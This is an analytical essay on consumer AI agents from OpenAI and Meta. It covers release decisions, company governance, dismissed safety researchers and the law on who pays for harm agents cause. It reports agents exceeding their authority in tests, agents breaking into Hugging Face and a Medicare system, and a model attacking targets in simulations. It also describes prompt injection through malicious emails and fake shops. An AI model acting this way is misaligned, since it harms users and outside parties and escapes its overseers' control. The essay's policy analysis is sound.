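The argument that attacks are difficult doesn't apply when there is no attacker. In OpenAI's tests, dots exceeded their authority more often than they fell for malicious emails. The difficulty of attacks is a decent reason to give households an agent that can pay only existing accounts, up to a modest limit. For wider powers, OpenAI needs separate evidence that dots stay within their authority.

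### Does the user stay in control?

OpenAI and Meta stress that the user decides what to connect and approves the important actions. Some of this control is built into dots. TechSpot reports that when a dot does research the user didn't request, it has read-only tools, so it can't send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Any action that follows goes through separate checks, and the user handles password changes.

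The read-only rule is one of the best safeguards in the product because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If a dot running at three in the morning misunderstands an email, it can't do much as a result. But the rule doesn't keep out malicious text. A dot may read a thief's note during its research and still have it in memory when it later proposes a payment, and then the household has to catch the problem.

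This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes that people can judge the requests they receive. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Some of OpenAI's other safeguards also rely on the user. If its misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI says it may ask the user to review the action before the work continues, but someone who has just approved an action by mistake may well approve it again.

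User control also doesn't justify the risks to other people. A household can consent to the risk that its agent will mishandle the household's money, but it can't consent on behalf of a plumber whose divorce the agent might reveal to the insurer, or a stranger whose place in a gym class it might cancel.

I think this reason justifies widely releasing the parts of an agent that read and draft. Whether it also justifies letting the agent act depends on how many requests the agent sends and how much of the relevant information they contain. Companies could measure both in a trial.

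### If one company waits, will another release anyway?

If OpenAI had kept dots in testing for another year, people who wanted a personal agent could have used Muse for free, or installed OpenClaw on their own computers with whatever protections they managed to set up. OpenAI would have lost customers, and the public might have been no safer, or even less safe if the alternatives were worse.

Companies that release agents late do risk losing customers to competitors. Jackson found users promising to move to Anthropic after the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, and thinks the companies further behind, such as Google, SpaceX and Meta, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns. An agent that already holds a family's logins is also hard to replace, so a company that arrives late can lose customers for years.

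The argument that rivals would release agents anyway is too broad, because it would equally have justified releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI didn't release. Anthropic faced the same rivals and put people on a waitlist. If all the companies accept the argument, they all release early, and each can truthfully say that the others would have done it anyway.

It also assumes that everyone who can't get a dot will get something worse. Many would keep doing tasks like paying bills themselves. A launch by a company of OpenAI's size creates demand as well as meeting it, because people who have never wanted an agent may try one that appears in the ChatGPT app they already use.

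Competition may explain when a company releases an agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent is ready. It is a much better argument for common rules, which would let a careful company wait without losing customers to a careless one.

### Who makes the decision at OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets out a formal process involving three bodies, all part of the company that profits from the launch. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

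After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It also introduced tests that a model of this kind must pass before staff can use it widely. The company wrote on 1 September that future models would require "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient".

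These rules were designed for disasters. OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An agent that pays the wrong person wouldn't come close to the threshold for any of those risks, however often it happened. OpenAI did test dots in detail for ordinary mistakes, but a finding that a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" doesn't settle whether a family should trust the model with a bank account.

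OpenAI also writes the policy and decides when its conditions have been met. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written partly with legal duties in mind, says that the *Preparedness Framework* may use its own definitions of catastrophic risk and sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. The extra commitments are welcome, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment more easily than it can escape a legal duty.

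### The three dismissals

A company's own safety researchers can object to a product before its launch, when outsiders often don't know about it. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

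Korbak had also criticised OpenAI in public. Forkast, a news site, reported that Korbak and a colleague, Marcus Williams, had said they were deeply concerned that Astra's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. This criticism makes the researchers' account easier to believe but doesn't confirm it. People who criticise their employer can also break its rules, and an AI company has good reasons to control information about unreleased models and security flaws. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three told METR, what OpenAI had agreed METR could receive, and whether OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other staff the same way.

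The dismissals could weaken OpenAI's checks even if the company's account is accurate. In a letter, the three people fired said they feared that what OpenAI said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A researcher who finds something worrying in a dot's records will probably hesitate more before mentioning it to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that effect by stating exactly what staff may tell evaluators without asking first.

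### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic has gone further in delaying its own work. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

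Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, as does work at other companies. But six weeks may still be enough to fix particular security problems, which is Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay.

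The pause affects personal agents less than it might seem to, because it applies only to new frontier models. Anthropic can keep admitting people from the waitlist for Claude Duet and serve them with models it has already released. The filters are also meant to stop people from misusing Claude, so they wouldn't stop Claude from signing a three-year insurance contract by mistake.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also proposed legislation that would apply to every leading developer. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

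David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators and paperwork that a small rival can't. But a power to block the riskiest training would mainly affect the few companies able to do such training, including Anthropic. How much the law would protect the leaders depends more on whether it exempts small developers than on who suggested it.

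### Can a company judge its own launch fairly?

A company knows more about its product than anyone else. OpenAI has the logs, the failed tests and the people who built dots, and a government office would need months to learn what OpenAI's engineers already know. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also shows that a company can reach an inconvenient conclusion about its own work.

Jackson accepts that the decision was probably right but thinks OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it. The company had repeatedly failed to control its models internally and had been slow to tell Australia about a break-in. It plans to build future versions on the base model it withheld, and the public has to trust the company to fix the faults and contain the model in the meantime. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

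I think Jackson is right about the incentives, which can sway even honest people. Someone has to decide whether an ambiguous test result is a reason to wait, and a person with a conference booked for Tuesday will tend to find reasons not to. Outside testing has already made a difference, since the UK AI Security Institute found Astra attacking targets in simulations after OpenAI's own similar test had recorded no such attempts. But outside testers without the power to stop a launch can inform the public while the company still makes the decision. The institute published its report on 28 September, when Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI launched dots on the same model the next day.

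Government approval for every new agent would have drawbacks too. Companies update their models every few weeks, and if an office took three months to review each one, people would sometimes be left using a less safe model while a safer one awaited approval. For household agents, a smaller change could provide much of the same protection. ChatGPT's Free plan doesn't yet include a dot. Before adding one, OpenAI could publish the rate of unauthorised payments and messages above which it would delay the release, and let an outside group measure that rate in the dots already in use.

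## Who pays when an agent does harm, and what does the law require?

Most of the law that applies when an AI agent causes harm predates such agents. The agent's user usually bears the loss unless a bank, a shop or the agent's developer has to refund the money. Refunds are fairly easy to get after a bad card purchase and much harder after a bank transfer. People harmed by someone else's agent can sue, but many of their losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

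### A car seat from a fake shop

Suppose the household asks its agent to buy a particular child's car seat. The agent finds one for $320, about $60 less than anywhere else, and pays with the saved credit card. The shop is fake, and a flimsy imitation arrives. Criminals could design such a shop to fool agents. Studies cited in Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* found that an item's position on a page and claims written to influence language models can both sway an agent's choice.

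The family's clearest legal claim is against the shop, which took money for something it never sent. That claim is probably worthless, because whoever ran the shop will have vanished.

The family is more likely to get its money back from the bank that issued the credit card. Under US law, customers can dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The family should reject the seat and write to the bank within 60 days of the first statement that includes the charge. The rules of the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, let the bank recover the money from the bank that handles the shop's card payments. If the shop's account is empty, the shop's bank normally takes the loss, which seems fair because it accepted the shop as a customer. The card network rarely pays anything.

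The family will therefore probably get its $320 back without anyone having to decide whether the agent was careless.

### Did the household authorise the purchase?

The outcome is less certain when the family's complaint is that the agent shouldn't have made the payment at all.

| What the agent did | Did the household authorise it? | Likely result in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the requested car seat from a fake credit-card merchant | Yes | A refund, because the goods were wrong |
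| Bought the wrong size from an honest shop | Probably | Depends on the shop's returns policy |
| Spent $900 when the family had set a limit of $350 | Disputed | Uncertain, because the family gave the agent the card |
| Bought gift cards because a thief's email told it to | No | Probably a refund, if the family can show what happened |
| Sent $380 by bank transfer to a thief posing as the plumber, after the family approved it | Yes | Often no refund |

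For debit cards and bank accounts, the main US law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which makes banks refund most unauthorised payments that customers report promptly. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave that person the card or password. If a man lends his nephew a debit card to buy milk and the nephew buys a television, the bank does not have to refund the man unless he had already told it that the nephew could no longer use the card.

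A bank could argue that an agent is like the nephew, and that the household must pay for whatever it does, even on a thief's instructions, because the household gave it the password. A court could instead treat the agent as a tool, like a phone. A thief who hijacked it would then have started the payment without authority, and the bank would have to refund it. The second view seems better for prompt injection, because the official commentary on the law already treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief gets the customer's card or password through fraud. That view doesn't help the family whose agent spent $900, since no thief was involved.

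The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, warns that payments by agents may expose more gaps in the 1978 law. Its members have an interest in how Congress fills those gaps because they would have to pay many of the refunds, but the nephew problem suggests that the gaps are real.

### What users agree to

The section on dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for the actions a dot takes, the content it shares and the transactions it makes on their behalf. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of changes to such documents, dates the section to the day after launch. Users must set suitable limits, review the dot's actions and messages, and monitor their accounts. If a payment goes wrong, they must promptly raise it with their bank or payment provider, and the section doesn't mention refunds from OpenAI.

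The duty to review is hard to reconcile with a product that people buy so that they can stop watching over routine tasks. OpenAI asks only for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", so users don't have to read every receipt a dot files. But a payment to a plumber surely needs checking, and the user is then responsible for noticing a false account number that the dot missed. The terms also state, in capital letters, that users should not enable an app unless they have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects ten of the 4,000 apps available to dots would have twenty documents to read.

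These terms make little difference to the family with the car seat, because a contract with OpenAI doesn't reduce what their bank legally owes them. The terms matter much more when the bank owes nothing and OpenAI is the only company left to ask for compensation.

Meta offers some protection for purchases. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's payment service, which creates a single-use card number. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. The single-use number prevents the fake shop from charging the card again, but the shop still has the first $320.

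AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that new terms at Moltbook, the social network for agents that Meta bought, made people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Those terms don't cover Muse. Meta revised its UK terms for Muse in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, before the launch there on 24 November. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), the CMA didn't give details of the changed clauses. Customers outside the UK therefore can't tell whether they have accepted terms the CMA wanted changed.

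### The banks' warning

On 22 September, two weeks after Muse came out, six banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches. The banks were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary, ASB. *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the banks think customers are enthusiastic about agents but the technology is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

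The banks worry that agents will ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protections. For example, if the household's agent had paid the fake shop by bank transfer to get a 5% discount, worth $16, the family would probably have lost the $304 it paid.

The banks plan to discuss these proposals with policymakers:

- companies should disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction;
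- it should be clearer how agents make decisions;
- customers' data should have better safeguards;
- shoppers and merchants should be free to choose which AI shopping services they use;
- different companies' systems should work together.

Disclosure seems the most useful of the five proposals, because a bank that knows an agent is paying could hold an unusual payment until the customer confirms it. The banks also reported that customers don't know whether they are protected or whom to contact when something goes wrong. Customers still wouldn't know who pays under any of the five proposals. The banks have a stake in who pays, since they fund many refunds and earn fees when people pay by card.

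Agents still account for a small share of shopping. The British retailer John Lewis told reporters in September that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. If that growth continues, the banks will soon have many of these disputes to settle.

### Proving what the user approved

Payment companies are developing records that could settle some of these disputes. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a system that lets the parties check a transaction's details when they investigate fraud or resolve a dispute. Each party receives only the information it needs, so a shop wouldn't have to see the rest of the household's instructions.

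Suppose the family had approved "one car seat, up to $350". A reliable record of this would quickly show that the agent had no authority to spend $900. In the fake shop case, the record would show that the family did authorise the purchase, so they could not claim the payment was unauthorised, but they could still complain about the goods. If the family had approved only "handle our bills", the record would prove very little, because almost any bill would fit.

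The records also have to work across different companies. Visa, Mastercard and the payment card issuer Rain have formed a standards group. In American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, an analyst named Bareisis says it is natural for the first companies to launch their own standards. Bareisis expects that these will have to converge, because competing standards raise costs and undermine trust.

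The American Banker opinion piece *Banks need to be at the table* argues that companies are building ways to accept agents' payments faster than ways to verify agents' identities, repeating a mistake from the early years of online shopping. Back then, companies made it easy to accept card payments online before they could check who was paying, and the resulting fraud cost billions of dollars and took years to contain. Banks start from a better position this time, since one-time card numbers and refund procedures already exist. But verifying the agent's identity wouldn't have prevented the $320 loss, because a genuine agent was dealing with a fake shop.

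### Will insurance cover it?

Some insurers are limiting their exposure to AI, while others sell cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. If a firm's insurer adopts the broadest of these, the firm's ordinary policy might no longer cover a customer's claim over something its agent did. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has offered companies cover since 2025 for claims arising from AI tools that perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard that agents must meet.

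Both kinds of insurer lack good data for setting prices. They need to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, but the companies that run agents don't publish enough to work this out. Many losses could also happen at once. Car crashes are mostly unrelated to each other, but millions of agents may share one model, so a single attack could affect many of them. If an attack took $3,000 from 1% of Muse's 10 million accounts, the total loss would be $300 million.

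Households have less choice of insurance. A typical American homeowner's policy covers a small amount for stolen cards, often $500, and excludes misuse by anyone the owner trusted with the card. An insurer could argue that this exclusion also applies to an agent.

### People who never chose to use an agent

Users can't accept risks on other people's behalf, so a warning to users is not an adequate response to a complaint from the buyer who drove to Matt Robb's building. OpenAI's terms also can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them.

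People usually reply that the law already protects strangers. Someone who carelessly injures another person must pay compensation, and so must a manufacturer whose defective product hurts a bystander, whatever the owner's manual said. Suppose an agent sells a household's old heater online and tells the buyer it's safe, although the maker has recalled it. If the heater starts a fire, the buyer can sue the household and perhaps the company behind the agent.

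Courts have been unwilling to let businesses blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

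American law is less settled on whether product liability covers software like this. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, go ahead. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case won't produce an appeals court ruling that other courts could follow.

The reply is convincing for fires and broken bones, but less so for the harm agents have mostly done to strangers so far. The keyboard buyer lost an hour and some petrol, and suing would cost far more. Meta also has the records that might show who was at fault. Even when purely financial losses are large, courts are often reluctant to award compensation for them in negligence cases.

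The stranger's privacy rights depend heavily on where he lives. In the EU and the UK, data protection law mostly exempts a family's private use of other people's emails, but it doesn't exempt a company that processes those emails for its own purposes. A plumber in Dublin could ask Meta what data it holds about him and seek compensation for unlawful use, while a plumber in Ohio has no equivalent federal law to rely on.

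### The rules in four places

The table separates law that courts and regulators can enforce from advice and proposals, as of early December 2026.

| Place | Binding law | Guidance and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal payment and computer-access laws; state negligence and product law; California's AB 316 | Cyber agencies' advice on agents (guidance); SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts (proposals) |
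| European Union | Data protection law; AI Act; payment law; new product liability rules from 9 December | Code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) |
| United Kingdom | Consumer, payment and data protection law | CMA's guidance on AI agents; regulators' letter to ministers |
| Singapore | Contract, electronic transactions and data protection law | Government framework for AI agents (voluntary) |

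The EU's AI Act focuses on preventing harm and doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Its strictest product rules apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list doesn't include paying a household's bills. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

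For victims, the new Product Liability Directive matters more. It treats software as a product and stops companies from using their terms to escape liability. If a defective agent injures someone or wipes a family's photographs, the maker has to pay even if nobody was careless. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence, which would help someone in the keyboard buyer's position if the directive covered their loss. The directive doesn't cover money sent to the wrong account or most breaches of privacy. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in other AI cases.

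The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, so the parties in an early case could first argue over whether a later update had changed dots enough to make them a new product.

In the UK, the family with the car seat would be in a strong position. For most credit card purchases costing over £100 and up to £30,000, the card company shares the shop's liability for misleading the customer or breaking the contract. This protection can fail if the agent pays through a service that sits between the card and the shop. UK banks must also reimburse up to £85,000 to most people tricked into sending a bank transfer. Parliament and regulators designed those rules for deceived people, so a bank might dispute a claim in which only the agent was deceived.

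On the day Muse launched, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) wrote that existing consumer law applies to personal agents, so companies must give customers clear information and fair terms. It had already published guidance for businesses that use agents. The guidance explains the law without adding to it, but the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A week before the launch, the CMA and three other regulators had written to ministers about developing such agents responsibly.

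Before the launch, Paul Arnold, the head of the UK's data regulator, told Meta that users must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). Radar Digital reports that Meta also made the regulator a voluntary commitment about monitoring. Arnold's standard does little for non-users unless the regulator also enforces their separate rights, because a user can understand and control Muse while it keeps notes on someone else, such as a plumber.

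In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. In an unusually relevant Singapore case, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and in 2020 the country's highest court ruled that this was a breach of contract. The judges considered what the programmer for the party that gained knew in order to decide whether that party had known about the mistake.

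That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. It would be hard to apply to the household's agent, because OpenAI's engineers know nothing about the car seat and can't predict exactly what the model will do. The case still suggests that a person who uses software to make a deal may have to honour it, even if nobody looked at the terms.

### Agents that enter other people's systems

A customer's permission may not be enough to let an agent use a website. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent could shop from inside customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Amazon would probably prove that the agent had customers' permission but not Amazon's. The order was preliminary, so it doesn't settle the law, and an appeals court put it on hold later that month.

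If other courts take the same view, an agent's maker could be breaking the law by using a household's Amazon password, even if the household gave it to the agent. Large websites would then have considerable power over which agents people can use.

Computer-crime laws generally depend on what a person intended or knew, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to, as in the Medicare case. A duty to report such break-ins promptly would be easier to enforce, and would address the delay in that case, which Australia didn't learn about for three months. Australia is planning stricter rules in response, but they aren't yet binding law.

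In the US, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would most help the owner of a hacked website, who could focus on what the model did rather than what OpenAI's staff knew. The keyboard buyer's case would be harder if Muse had followed its user's instructions. The household wouldn't be covered when its own agent wastes its money, because it isn't a third party.

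The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The other two major proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, aren't law either, and focus on government oversight of powerful models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until about July 2028.
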